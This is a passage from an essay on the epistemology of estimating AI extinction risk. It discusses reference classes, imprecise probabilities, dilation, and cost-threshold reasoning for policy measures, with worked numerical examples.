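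If Hájek is right, we can't dismiss an estimate just because its author had to choose a reference class, or we would have to dismiss car insurers' estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that insurers' estimates and estimates of existential risk differ in degree, but the difference is large. Choosing different drivers might change an accident estimate by 20%, while choosing different primates changed the extinction estimate in Freitas-Groff's comparison by a factor of 450.

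Insurers can also correct their choices. If they put young drivers in the wrong class, they will lose money on them and can change the classes. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), argue that the problem becomes more manageable for someone who makes many predictions at once, although statistical tools still can't solve it for an individual case. Extinction is an individual case, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Talbot Page's remark that with a hazard of this kind "there is only one 'trial'".

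Another defence compares the estimates with share prices. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that a company doesn't go bankrupt often enough for investors to measure the rate, so they guess the probability. Their guesses influence the share price, and serious institutions act on that price. A reader objected that traders have money at stake, unlike most researchers who estimate extinction risk. Traders also follow many companies, some of which fail, so they can check how good their guesses were.

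These comparisons show that estimates of extinction risk are the same kind of thing as other probabilities, but give us no reason to think those estimates are as reliable.

### A range instead of a number

It may be a mistake to ask for a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses how strongly a rational person should believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Even if 0.75 seems right, no evidence we have could justify choosing it over 0.75001. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value at all, as the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix* recounts.

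On the imprecise account, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions instead of one. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder explains that the set should include every function compatible with the evidence. The survey *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a group of avatars, which we can think of as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. If the members' estimates of a risk range from 0.1% to 10%, the person's belief covers that whole range.

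Bradley argues that this approach can also solve the puzzle of the cubes. Someone who can't choose between length, area and volume could, for instance, keep all three and say the chance is between 1 in 8 and 1 in 2.

But each end of a range needs a number too. If evidence can't distinguish 0.75 from 0.75001, it can't show that a range stops at exactly 10% either. Lyon (2017) treats imprecise probabilities as vague, which suggests a range with blurred edges. That avoids a sudden stop at 10%, but somebody still has to say roughly where the edges are. Their placement matters a great deal for extinction from AI, because the XPT forecasts span more than five orders of magnitude even without the most extreme answers, and a range that wide is little help to a government.

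Seeing the same evidence may not narrow the range of estimates. Committee members who start far apart can remain far apart, as the tournament's two sides did. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, a range from 0.1% to 10% becomes about 1% to 53%.

If the committee starts with every probability between 0 and 1, the range doesn't move at all. Whatever the evidence, some members started low enough to remain near 0 and others high enough to remain near 1. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* attributes this objection to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. It adds that the known solutions seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Bradley replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't have the problem.

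Ranges of estimates do narrow when people can observe many trials. Suppose two committee members put the failure rate of a new machine at 0.1% and 10%, and each gives their estimate as much weight as evidence from ten earlier machines. After they see ten failures in 1,000 machines, their estimates would be 0.99% and 1.09%. They would have no such series of trials for extinction.

Evidence can even make a belief less precise. Suppose your probability for an AI catastrophe is a range from 0.1% to 10%. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and you give heads exactly 50%. A reliable witness who knows the future then tells you only that the coin landed heads if AI will cause a catastrophe, and tails if it won't. Your probability for heads must now equal your probability for the catastrophe, so it becomes the range from 0.1% to 10%. Critics often count this effect, called dilation, against imprecise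 probability. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories.

Ranges also cause trouble when people have to choose. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines offering two bets to someone whose probability for an event runs from 10% to 80%. The first bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in her range, so she may turn down both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. She could adopt a rule of taking the second bet only if she took the first, but it seems odd for her earlier choice to determine whether the second bet is worth taking.

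### Does refusing to give a number avoid judgement?

In *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs*, Chappell argues that people who say a benefit can't be quantified usually go on to ignore it, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A reader answered that many quantified analyses are just gut feelings with a number attached. Another pointed out that the number at least makes a gut feeling easier to criticise.

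A decision does imply something about the risk, but less than Chappell suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $500 trillion and turns down a $2 billion measure that would remove 1% of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.04%. Ministers may have refused it because they think the risk is lower than that, because they doubt the measure would work so well, or because they see a better use for the money. An outsider can infer only that they didn't think it was worth buying.

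A third reader of Chappell's essay describes a way to avoid even that implication. Someone can suspend judgement about the total consequences and decide for other reasons, such as a moral theory that doesn't depend on those consequences. The reader says the coherence theorems allow this, and seems to be right. Savage's proof assumes that people can rank every pair of options. Someone who won't rank two of them violates that assumption, but can't lose money to a bookmaker without betting.

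Planners often work without probabilities too. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that governments and oil companies looking 50 to 100 years ahead use scenario planning and look for robust decisions, which turn out acceptably in many possible futures. These methods are useful, but somebody has to choose which futures to consider. If planners leave out the loss of control over AI, they are treating it as too unlikely to prepare for.

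Critics of these estimates make such judgements too. Thorstad has said that if he had to give a figure for existential risk, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They argue in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

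### When a threshold is enough

Some decisions don't require anyone to settle the number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. To see whether a measure suits a range, we can work out the lowest risk at which it is worth its cost:

threshold = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of avoiding the catastrophe)

The table compares three measures. As before, a catastrophe is valued at $500 trillion and each measure removes 1% of the risk. Estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 10%.

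| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.04% | Worth it across the whole range |
| $250 billion | 5% | Depends on the disputed number |
| $1 trillion | 20% | Not worth it anywhere in the range |

People at opposite ends of the range can agree to buy the first measure and reject the third.

The method relies on other disputed figures, however. If the cheapest measure removed only 0.01% of the risk, it would be worth buying only if the risk were above 4%. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubts that anyone can say what share of the risk from AI a measure would remove. Analysts can compare climate policies with a world in which nobody tries to limit the damage. It isn't clear what a world without precautions would look like for AI, since customers want AI that does what they ask and companies therefore already try to make their systems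 controllable.

The threshold argument also depends on the lower bound of the range. At Thorstad's figure of one in five million, the $2 billion measure would have an expected benefit of only $1 million, so anyone who uses the argument must explain why the risk is unlikely to be far below 0.1%. The lower bound matters less for measures with other benefits. Better ventilation in hospitals, for example, might be worth its cost for the reduction in ordinary influenza alone.

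If the value at stake is large enough, the probability needed to justify acting falls close to zero. Bostrom has argued that even a 1% chance of 10^54 future people would make a tiny reduction in existential risk worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp compare this kind of reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. If any chance above zero is given its full weight in the calculation, the victim should hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest setting a minimum level of plausibility and giving no significant attention to risks that fall below it.

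The minimum would itself be open to dispute. On Reflective Altruism, Thorstad lists three proposed cut-offs: the Marquis de Condorcet's (about 1 in 100,000), Émile Borel's (1 in a million) and Bradley Monton's (1 in 2 quadrillion). His own estimate for AI is small enough to ignore under the first two but not under the third. Every figure from 0.1% to 10% is far above all three, so people whose estimates fall in that range don't need to agree on which cut-off to use.

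Governments need to settle the dispute about the risk before deciding on the $250 billion measure. If the risk is 0.1%, the measure's expected benefit is $5 billion, and buying it wastes $245 billion. If the risk is 10%, the expected benefit is $500 billion, and refusing it forgoes a net gain of $250 billion. The two mistakes are almost equally costly, so a government can't decide from the range alone. It has to judge how likely the high estimates are to be right.
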